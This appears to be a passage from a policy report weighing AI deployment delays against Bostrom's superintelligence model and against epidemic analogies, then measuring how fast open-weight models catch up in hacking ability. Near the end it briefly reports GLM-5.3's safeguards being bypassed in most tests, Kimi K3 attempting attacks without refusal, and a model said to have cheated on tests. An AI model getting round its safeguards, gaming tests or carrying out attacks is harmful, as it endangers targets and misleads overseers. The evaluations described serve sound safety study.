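Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence makes waiting look much more harmful. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but may die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could cure or prevent much of what kills them.

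He counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes they would live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely and so live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately is better than never launching when (1 − x) · 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

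The launch date that maximizes expected years of life in his model follows nearly the same stopping rule as before, but with the ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year in place of the background chance of catastrophe. In the example with a 20% risk shrinking at 10% a year, the best wait drops from 14 years to less than four months. With an initial risk of 50%, it is about nine and a half years. If the risk shrinks by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best under his formula even at a 50% risk, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

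Bostrom varies these assumptions. Giving less weight to later years of life usually lengthens the best delay, and expecting life to be much better after the launch shortens it. In most cases the best delay is still no more than a few years.

The timing of the delay also matters. Researchers can probably learn more about safety once they have the actual system to study, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This pause resembles an access delay, since the developer already has the system and holds back its use. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive when a leading developer uses some of its own lead to pause, because this needs no new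 enforcement regime and ends when a competitor catches up.

He also lists ways a pause on development could backfire. People would remain exposed to dangers from existing AI, and if chips and algorithms kept improving, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ended.

The main objection is to counting only existing people. On this view, a 96% chance that everyone dies is acceptable in exchange for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. Most people would refuse that gamble, many of them partly because they want their grandchildren to have lives of their own and humanity to continue. Bostrom considers affection for younger relatives, but thinks affection for older ones may roughly cancel it out. His reply doesn't address concern for people who have not been born.

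If future generations count, the extinction of humanity must be weighed differently from a person's death from heart disease. The main risk of waiting is then that humanity goes extinct in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the launch that Bostrom's formula would delay by less than four months is worth delaying by 30 years, given the same AI risk and the same progress in safety.

Few governments give people a thousand years from now nearly equal weight, so the assumption isn't absurd as one part of a moral view. But it is the main reason the analysis produces short waits. Bostrom acknowledges this. He leaves the other perspective for later, says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and cites his own 2003 paper, in which very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

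### Does the dangerous period end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has become powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. On this view, humanity will be fairly safe if it survives this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed depends on something like this being true. Supporters of delay often rely on it too when they say that preventing a catastrophe now would secure a very long future.

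David Thorstad challenges the idea in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% per century and somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk stays at 20% in every later century, the gain is worth a tenth of a century of human life, because another catastrophe is likely to follow soon. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the gain is worth 160 centuries, but if the risk falls only to 1%, the gain is worth 1.6 centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries instead of two, the gain is again about a tenth of a century. A time of perils therefore makes reducing risk now much more valuable only if it is short and the world afterwards is extremely safe.

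Thorstad doubts both conditions. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they offer little detail on how that would reduce the risk so much and so quickly. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but natural disasters make up a tiny part of the 1 in 6 total risk that Ord estimates for this century, and an engineered pathogen could spread to Mars.

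He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But he criticizes Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for making consumption drive the risk, when dangers such as bioterrorism come mainly from technology. He adds that safety is a global public good, so every country would rather let others provide it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now let the hazard rise directly with technology, and believe that their new model answers him. It answers the first criticism but not the second, because it still assumes an optimal planner, and they accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

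Another reply is that a time of perils can matter even if we aren't confident in it. Thorstad has conceded, in an online discussion, that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version can give risk reduction enormous value in these models. The disagreement is then about how small the chance is. It would be strange for a risk to rise sharply, then fall and stay near zero forever, but also for a risk that was low throughout human history to jump to 20% per century and stay there. Neither seems strange enough to rule out without knowing what causes the risk.

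If most of the danger lies in a single transition, such as the launch of superintelligence, the risk would naturally fall once people are through it. Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils.

The capabilities that developers restrict to prevent misuse may not work this way. Nuclear weapons have been a danger ever since they arrived in 1945. A public model that helped people make pathogens would also create a lasting danger, which would shrink only as defences improved. Releasing it would be a transition into a state risk, and a delay would keep the world out of that state for longer.

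Merely delaying a dangerous period may bring little benefit. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the value of scientific research when dangerous new technologies are on the way, and compares a dangerous period that starts next year with one that starts in 15 years. Under the risk estimates of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, the start date makes essentially no difference to the return on science. Under another set of forecasts, starting next year rather than in 15 years lowers the return by about 5%. The later start also raises the level of hazard at which research stops being worthwhile by only about 17%.

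### Delaying a technology and delaying access to it

Most of these arguments for speed are based on all the benefits of a technology, but an access restriction withholds it only from some users. If a developer gives a hacking model only to vetted defenders for a year, the only deaths that count against the restriction are those, out of the 170,000 a day, that the excluded users would have prevented.

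The case against waiting should therefore include only the harm that wider access would have prevented during the delay. In the time-driven case from the arithmetic of delay, the first year of restriction lowered total risk by 6.7 percentage points, the second by 4.3 and the third by 2.7. Suppose keeping the public out also made some unrelated catastrophe 3 points more likely each year, because excluded researchers could not work on preventing it. Delay would then be worthwhile for two years but not for a third.

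If vetted users could do nearly all of that protective work, the delay might add only 0.1 points of risk a year. It would then be worth continuing for nine years if the restriction kept working that long. That is unlikely when the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls so quickly.

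## Flattening the curve: did delaying infections reduce deaths?

In March 2020, health officials in many countries asked people to stay apart to "flatten the curve", meaning the graph of COVID-19 cases over time. The usual drawing showed a tall, narrow curve rising far above a dashed line marking hospital capacity. A second curve showed the same epidemic spreading more slowly, and it was low and wide enough to stay below the line.

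The two humps often had about the same area, which would mean that about the same number of people caught the virus either way. The Swedish epidemiologist Johan Giesecke predicted this in spring 2020 in *Does lockdown really decrease Covid deaths?*. He argued that nearly everyone would be exposed, that cases would reappear once governments eased restrictions, and that a lockdown "only pushes the severe cases into the future". He expected countries to have similar death tolls a year later, whatever their governments did. He granted that slower spread had kept hospitals from being overloaded. He also granted that good drugs might come, but he thought the pandemic was moving too fast to count on them, and he doubted that vaccines would work very well.

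Opponents of restricting AI models make much the same argument about misuse. For epidemics, researchers can test it against death counts. Delay could have reduced deaths in four ways: hospitals could avoid overload, doctors could learn better treatments, people could get vaccinated before their first infection, and slower spread could mean fewer infections in total. The last is the least obvious because it needs no new medicine.

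### Why slower spread infects fewer people

The basic epidemic model goes back to a 1927 paper by Kermack and McKendrick. It divides a population into the share who can still catch the disease (S), the share who have it now (I) and the share who have recovered and are immune (R). With β as the rate of transmission and γ as the rate of recovery,

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI, dR/dt = γI.

The ratio β/γ is R0, the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Infections grow while βS is greater than γ, or equivalently, while S is above 1/R0. If R0 is 2.5, growth stops once S falls to 40%. The other 60% is the herd-immunity threshold.

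The epidemic continues past the threshold, because many people are still infectious when it gets there. To find where it ends, divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0·S). Integrating this shows that S + I − ln(S)/R0 never changes. At the start, S is almost 1 and I is almost 0, so the sum is 1. At the end I is 0 again, so the share who never catch the disease, S∞, satisfies

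S∞ = exp(−R0(1 − S∞)).

For an R0 of 2.5, S∞ is 10.7%, so about 89% of people catch the disease, 29 percentage points more than the threshold. Epidemiologists call this excess the overshoot. In *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023) proved that the overshoot in this model never exceeds 29.8% of the population and is largest when R0 is about 2.15. The first strain of COVID-19 would therefore produce close to the largest possible overshoot in the model.

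They also checked the model against the Brazilian city of Manaus, where the first wave of 2020 spread with few controls. With their R0 estimate of about 2.3, the model predicts that 57% of people would have caught the virus by the peak and 86% by the end, an overshoot of 29 percentage points. Antibody surveys suggested 36% and 66%, an overshoot of 30 points. The model nearly matched the surveys on overshoot but was about 20 points too high on both totals, so it is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

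Suppose a government cuts transmission by a fixed amount until the first wave has died out, and then lifts all controls while a few cases remain. With an R0 of 2.5, the model gives these results:

| Cut in transmission | Infected before controls end | Infected in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 39% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 37% | 77% |
| 60% or more | Almost nobody | 89% |

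A 39% cut does best because the first wave ends exactly at the herd immunity threshold, so the virus cannot return when controls end. It prevents a third of all infections without a vaccine. Stronger controls leave so many people susceptible that a second wave follows. *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* finds the same pattern in simulations with an R0 of 1.5, where strong controls also cost more while they last. According to *How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks*, when a government can sustain controls for only a limited time, controls that are too strong can be as bad as controls that are too weak.

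Slowing an epidemic therefore lowers the total number of infections, because fewer people are infectious when the population reaches the herd immunity threshold. Postponing an epidemic without slowing it leaves the total unchanged, as in the single-release model, because immunity from infection is a kind of exposure-driven improvement. A country that keeps the virus out for a year and then opens its borders, with nothing else changed, still ends up with 89% infected.

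The ranking in the table reverses if a vaccine is coming. The strongest controls are then the best, because the people they protect can get vaccinated before the controls end, whereas a 39% cut might let most of the population catch the virus before the vaccine arrives. Governments had to choose in early 2020 without knowing whether a vaccine would arrive in time, and much of the dispute with Giesecke was about whether it would.

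### American cities and Pacific islands in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 shows what delay could do when no vaccine was coming. American cities closed schools, churches and theatres at different times and for different periods. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, by Markel, Lipman and colleagues, compares deaths in 43 of these cities over 24 weeks. St. Louis acted early, and in its worst week 30 people died per 100,000. In Philadelphia, where officials allowed a city-wide parade before they banned gatherings, the figure was 250. St. Louis's peak was therefore about an eighth of Philadelphia's, but its total death rate over the 24 weeks was about half, at 358 per 100,000 compared with 748.

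Other comparisons show the same gap between peak and total deaths. Richard Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch studied 17 cities and found that those that acted early had peak death rates about half as high as the others, but only 20% fewer deaths overall, according to Scientific American's *Quick Action Slowed Spread of 1918 Flu*. Martin Bootsma and Neil Ferguson fitted an epidemic model to 16 cities in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007). They estimated that the most effective measures cut transmission by up to 30–50%. Total deaths fell by only 10–30%, because many residents were still vulnerable when the measures ended, as CIDRAP News explained in *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007). Because no vaccine was in prospect, this is probably the best available measure of what slower spread can achieve by itself.

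San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City slowed the virus most, and all four had a second peak in deaths. "Largely they were just delaying the inevitable," Ferguson told Scientific American. Markel and colleagues found that no city had a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force. In cities with two peaks, deaths fell after the measures began and typically rose again after they ended. Comparing each city with itself over time gives better evidence that the measures mattered than comparing different cities.

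Bootsma and Ferguson also estimated that deaths in San Francisco would have been 25% higher without its measures. If the city had kept them in place from September 1918 to May 1919, deaths might have been more than 90% lower, according to Medical Xpress' *Rapid response was crucial to containing the 1918 flu pandemic* (2007). But the second estimate stops in May 1919, when most San Franciscans would still have been susceptible and influenza vaccines were more than two decades away. Whether those people would have survived depends on whether the virus came back, and in what form. Lipsitch said that the main benefit of slowing transmission was to buy time for a vaccine, and that "anything else is just delay."

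In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020), the economist Robert Barro doubts even the 10–30% estimate. He points out that cities with more deaths had more reason to impose measures, which makes simple comparisons misleading. He therefore used each city's distance from Boston, where the second wave first appeared, to isolate differences in policy that the deaths had not caused. Longer measures clearly lowered the peak death rate relative to the average, but their effect on total deaths was small and statistically insignificant. He suggests that the measures were too short, at about a month each on average, or that they mainly delayed deaths. His central estimate is that a typical increase in the length of the measures lowered deaths by about 8%, with wide uncertainty, so his results do not rule out a modest benefit.

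Australia had a lower death rate than New Zealand, though the reason is uncertain. It began quarantining arriving ships in October 1918 and kept the pandemic out until January 1919, three months after it appeared in New Zealand, which had no systematic border controls. About 2.4 people per 1,000 died in mainland Australia, against 7.4 in New Zealand, as McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) report in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*. Tasmania, which had its own quarantine, avoided the virus until August 1919 and lost 0.81 per 1,000. Influenza did not reach American Samoa until 1920 and caused no recorded deaths there, while Western Samoa, which had no quarantine, lost about a fifth of its people.

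The virus may have become milder with time, and Tasmania's chief health officer thought the infection was less severe there than on the mainland. If so, the danger fell without anyone working to reduce it. McLeod and colleagues say that good data on this are lacking, and that differences in poverty, crowding or earlier immunity may explain part of the gap.

### What changed while people waited for a COVID-19 vaccine

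In 2020, unlike in 1918, medicine could improve within months. The most immediate concern, though, was crowded hospitals. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* followed 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US veterans' hospitals. Patients treated in intensive care when demand peaked had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when demand was low. Some of that difference may come from patients being sicker during surges, a problem that *COVID-19 Admission Rates and Changes in Care Quality in US Hospitals* raises for such studies in general. Surges also hurt people without COVID-19. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) describes hospitals that suspended many preventive and elective procedures, which made some patients' serious conditions worse.

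The clearest evidence on treatment comes from RECOVERY, a British trial that enrolled patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020. According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, researchers randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 to usual care. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care, so the drug saved one life for every eight ventilated patients treated. Across all patients, the rates were 22.9% and 25.7%, or one life saved for every 36 treated, and those who didn't need oxygen did not benefit. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that six other randomized trials of corticosteroids found no difference in mortality, and that researchers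 stopped running such trials after RECOVERY published its results.

A person who caught the virus in autumn 2020 instead of March could benefit from this result. But the trial needed thousands of sick people, so time alone didn't produce the improvement. Countries that had kept the virus out learned the result without supplying patients. If every country had delayed infections equally well, doctors would have learned more slowly.

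Vaccines had a much larger effect. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated from reported deaths that vaccination prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 185 countries in its first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated far fewer, about 2.5 million up to 2024. Neither number directly measures the value of delay, because vaccines also protected people in places where the virus had already spread widely.

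Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, estimate that precautions and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 American lives compared with a world without vaccines. They explain that about 68% of Americans got vaccinated before their first infection, which made that infection much less dangerous. If people had not changed their behaviour in 2020, the vast majority would have caught the virus before vaccines reached them. Without vaccines, the same precautions would have slowed the spread but not prevented it.

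Giesecke was therefore right that cases would come back, but wrong about what would follow. Most of the benefit came from combining delayed infections with vaccination, and some of it was lost when people were vaccinated late. According to Atkeson and Kissler, vaccine hesitancy and slower vaccination in the second half of 2021 led to a further 273,000 preventable American deaths.

Some things also got worse during the wait. The virus evolved into more transmissible variants. If R0 doubles from 2.5 to 5, the herd-immunity threshold rises from 60% to 80%, and an unchecked epidemic infects more than 99% of people. *Outbreak control management* notes that vaccine protection dropped against the Omicron variant and weakened with time. Delaying infection too long after vaccination could therefore leave people less protected. Unless a booster had restored their protection, people vaccinated early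 in 2021 who first met the virus a year later had less of it than those who met the virus within a few months.

### Hong Kong and New Zealand in early 2022

Hong Kong and New Zealand had both postponed mass infection for two years when Omicron arrived. Hong Kong reported only 213 deaths from COVID-19 between February 2020 and December 2021. Nearly all immunity in both places came from vaccination because so few people had caught the virus. Both had safe vaccines for most of the second year, but they had used the delay differently.

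By late December 2021, 64% of Hong Kong's eligible population had two vaccine doses, but coverage was lowest among the oldest residents, who were by far the most likely to die. It was 49% among people aged 60 and over, 45% among those in their seventies, and 18% among those aged 80 and over. In New Zealand, 95% of people aged 60 and over had two doses.

*COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022), an analysis by the Chinese and US disease control agencies, compares the Omicron outbreaks in Hong Kong and New Zealand. Officials found Hong Kong's first Omicron cluster on 6 January 2022. By 21 March, the city had reported more than a million cases and 5,906 deaths, 28 times as many deaths as in the previous two years. Cases rose about as steeply in New Zealand, but over the period compared, daily deaths peaked at 2.1 per million people there and at 38.0 per million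 in Hong Kong.

They attribute Hong Kong's death toll mainly to deaths among unvaccinated older people. Of those who died, 96% were aged 60 or over, and 70% of the dead in that age group had received no vaccine dose. Among all people aged 60 or over, 10,076 per million of the unvaccinated died, compared with 473 per million of those with two or more doses, a 21-fold difference.

That ratio is probably too high. A rate of 473 per million from 662 deaths implies that 1.4 million people had two doses, but only 1.0 million had them in December. The rate seems to count people who got their doses during the outbreak as if they had been protected throughout. Using December's coverage gives a ratio of about six, which is probably too low because some of the vaccinated people who died had only recently got their doses.

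The same figures give a rough estimate of how many deaths better preparation could have prevented. If everyone over 60 had faced the same death rate as people their age with two doses, 1,400 to 2,800 of them would have died instead of 5,655, a reduction of half to three quarters. This assumes that vaccinated people were not healthier to begin with. Hong Kong's peak would still have been several times New Zealand's, so part of the gap must have other causes. Hong Kong is far more densely populated, and only 7% of its over-60s had a booster when the wave began. Many of its residents had received Sinovac, an inactivated vaccine, and an unusually large share of its old people lived in care homes, according to *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality*.

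Hong Kong's success in containing the virus may have discouraged vaccination. Smith and colleagues say the reasons for low coverage are unclear, but cite a June 2021 survey in which 57% of participants were hesitant about or opposed to vaccination. They add that two years of success might have made residents complacent, especially older people. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* reaches a similar view, and also attributes low coverage to the plan to keep containing the virus however many people were vaccinated. If residents expected containment to last, they had little reason to hurry. Singapore, by contrast, treated containment as temporary until enough vulnerable people were vaccinated, and had a much lower death rate when Omicron arrived.

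Hong Kong's vaccination rate rose quickly once people were dying. Two-dose coverage among those aged 80 and over reached only 18% in the first ten months that vaccines were available, then rose to 39% by 21 March, less than three months later. In the single-release model's terms, New Zealand's improvement was mostly time-driven, whereas more than half of the improvement among the oldest people in Hong Kong came only with exposure. Both places could get the same vaccines and had about the same delay, so the technology did not fix the rate of improvement, and governments and residents had a large influence on it.

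Even in New Zealand, deaths from all causes ran about 10% above normal during the Omicron wave, according to *The shift of percent excess mortality from zero-COVID policy to living-with-COVID policy*. Hong Kong used its delay badly, but that was still better than no delay, partly because many younger people there had been vaccinated. It recorded about 1,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2022, while the United States, which never suppressed the virus, had passed 3,000 per million by May of that year.

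China went through something similar on a much larger scale. On 7 December 2022, at the start of winter, the government dropped most of its strict controls at once after nearly three years. About a third of people over 80 had not completed a first course of vaccination, and only about 40% had a booster. Most of the population caught the virus within weeks. Health authorities reported about 60,000 hospital deaths by mid-January, but outside estimates of excess deaths mostly fall between one and two million. The larger figures are plausible because Hong Kong's death rate up to 21 March 2022, 799 per million, would mean 1.1 million deaths among 1.4 billion people. The Chinese government had nine months after Hong Kong's wave to vaccinate more old people.

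### Viruses and deliberate attackers

Limited capacity to respond matters for attacks as much as for epidemics. If a region has enough specialists to restore two hospital networks at a time, ten ransomware attacks in one week will do more damage than ten spread over a year. Software maintainers, too, can handle only so many reports of flaws at once. A restriction that spreads attacks out can therefore reduce harm even if it prevents none of them. But a developer that keeps a model closed for a year and then gives it to everybody on the same day only delays the surge.

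Delay is also more valuable when a lasting defence is on the way and will reach the people who need it. A patch that blocks a whole class of attacks could serve the same purpose as the vaccine. Hong Kong shows why average coverage is a poor measure of readiness. Even if 64% of a country's organisations have installed the patch, most of its small hospitals, which have the fewest staff to cope with a breach, may still lack it.

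Attackers would make that gap worse, because they can look for the weakest targets, while a virus reaches vulnerable people only through chance contact. Herd immunity doesn't help much either. When 60% of people are immune to a virus, the rest are less likely to meet someone infectious, but criminals can still attack the 40% of hospitals that haven't patched their systems after the other 60% have. So the reduction in overshoot, which might have saved 10–30% of the lives lost in some cities in 1918, has no close counterpart in most kinds of misuse.

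Attackers can also plan. While a model is restricted, they can choose targets and collect stolen passwords, then strike when the model becomes available or when responders are busy. In that case, the delay gives both sides time to prepare. But unlike a virus, an attacker may lose interest or get arrested during the wait.

A pathogen made with the help of AI would combine the two. A person would choose where and when to release it, perhaps in several cities at once, and it would then spread from person to person like any other contagious disease. Stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would help against it for the same reasons they help in a natural epidemic.

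## How long a restriction holds before substitutes appear

A developer that withholds a model can't control when attackers will get the same capability from somewhere else. For hacking, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. In the earlier example where all improvement is time-driven, a four-month delay lowers total risk from 18.1% to only 15.6% and a seven-month delay to only 13.9%, compared with 11.4% for a year's delay.

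### Five routes to a substitute

The simplest way for a substitute to appear is for another developer to build one independently. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*) and gave it only to selected users. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in hacking ability the same month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic could not restrict access to GPT-5.5, so much depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

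A developer can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the stronger model's answers. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was an unauthorized copy of this kind, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion remains unproven. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that such copies do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier Z.ai model. Withholding a model makes it harder to distill, since imitators need its answers, but they can still distill slightly weaker models that are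 on sale.

Theft may be the fastest route, because a thief who takes the weights has the exact capability at once, possibly before the developer has announced the model. But a thief may keep the weights secret, whereas a rival's open release gives the capability to everyone. If a developer lets the public use a model with safeguards, an attacker who defeats the safeguards doesn't need another model.

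Outsiders cannot easily tell how long theft or secret development takes. The lag of open-weight models is easier to measure because release dates are public and anyone can test the models.

### What AISI measured in July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

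The first test had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen suited someone technical who knew little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second test used simulated networks, in which a model had to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack path would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) each.

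| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on "The Last Ones" | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | $46, against $85 for either Opus model | $1.19, against $85 for either Opus model |
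| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concluded that open models now trail by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on "The Last Ones" than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. That result implies that V4-Pro trailed by more than seven months. Two models are also weak evidence of a trend, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 in July, when it judged the model similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

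AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

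GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from before April 2026. AISI's most important warning was that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made since.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can handle, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, these figures imply that open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can.

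### Kimi K3: better, but well short of the frontier

The first test of AISI's question came within weeks, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with plans to publish its weights by 27 July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

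The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it completes toward an exploit (a working attack on the flaw). The last stage lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that stage for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average.

But averages can be misleading when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten runs, while the best US models did so in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it and gives it a way in.

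The US models were tested with safeguards off to measure what they can do, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3 is weaker, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so it may be more useful to an attacker who cannot get around the US models' safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 and the end of Mythos Preview's lead

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai released the weights two weeks later under an MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. If GLM-5.3 is an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview, the restriction that began on 7 April held for just under five months.

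Anthropic argued on 29 September that such models had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

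Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and keeps its own weights closed, so it benefits if people think open release is dangerous. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) makes this point and adds that the concern can be both genuine and convenient. Z.ai has an interest in making its model look strong, but in its own tests GLM-5.3 was well behind Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws (54.4% against 78.0%), though level with it at finding them, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

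Organisations that sell neither model put GLM-5.3 further from the frontier than Anthropic's comparison might suggest. In September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open model so far, but about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench against 100% for the best US model, and 9.4% against 44.4% on another exploit benchmark. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt. The best models had also improved since April, so a model could be close to Mythos Preview and still far behind the best model of September.

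In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate of the lag. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. CAISI's estimate of four months points to about when Mythos Preview was announced. The two estimates therefore conflict on whether anyone outside had matched Mythos Preview by late August. One explanation is that GLM-5.3 has nearly caught up at building exploits, which Anthropic tested, but not across the wider set of skills in Epoch AI's index.

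The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so a lag of more than five months is plausible.

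Tests that use public code probably overstate how well both open and closed models find new flaws. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in open-source software, code memorized during training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The model could compare the altered code with the version it had memorized, which an attacker looking for an unknown flaw in new software can't do. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the measured lag is unclear.

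A substitute can also improve abruptly, as GLM-5.3 did. eWeek reported that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and that Z.ai attributed all the gains to further training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A developer that planned its restriction around Kimi K3's results in July would have faced a much stronger open model within a few weeks.

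### Lags outside hacking

In its latest estimate of general ability, from May 2026, Epoch AI says the best open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. It puts the gap at 8 points on its index of overall capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was around three months, so there is no sign that the general lag has been shrinking, as AISI found the lag in hacking has.

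Nobody appears to have published a comparable lag for biology. AISI warned against generalizing from its hacking results to other capabilities, and the general lag is a poor replacement because a model can improve at mathematics and programming without getting better at guiding someone through laboratory work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it was compared with. That suggests an open model could be more willing to help with biology, but it doesn't show how capable that help would be.

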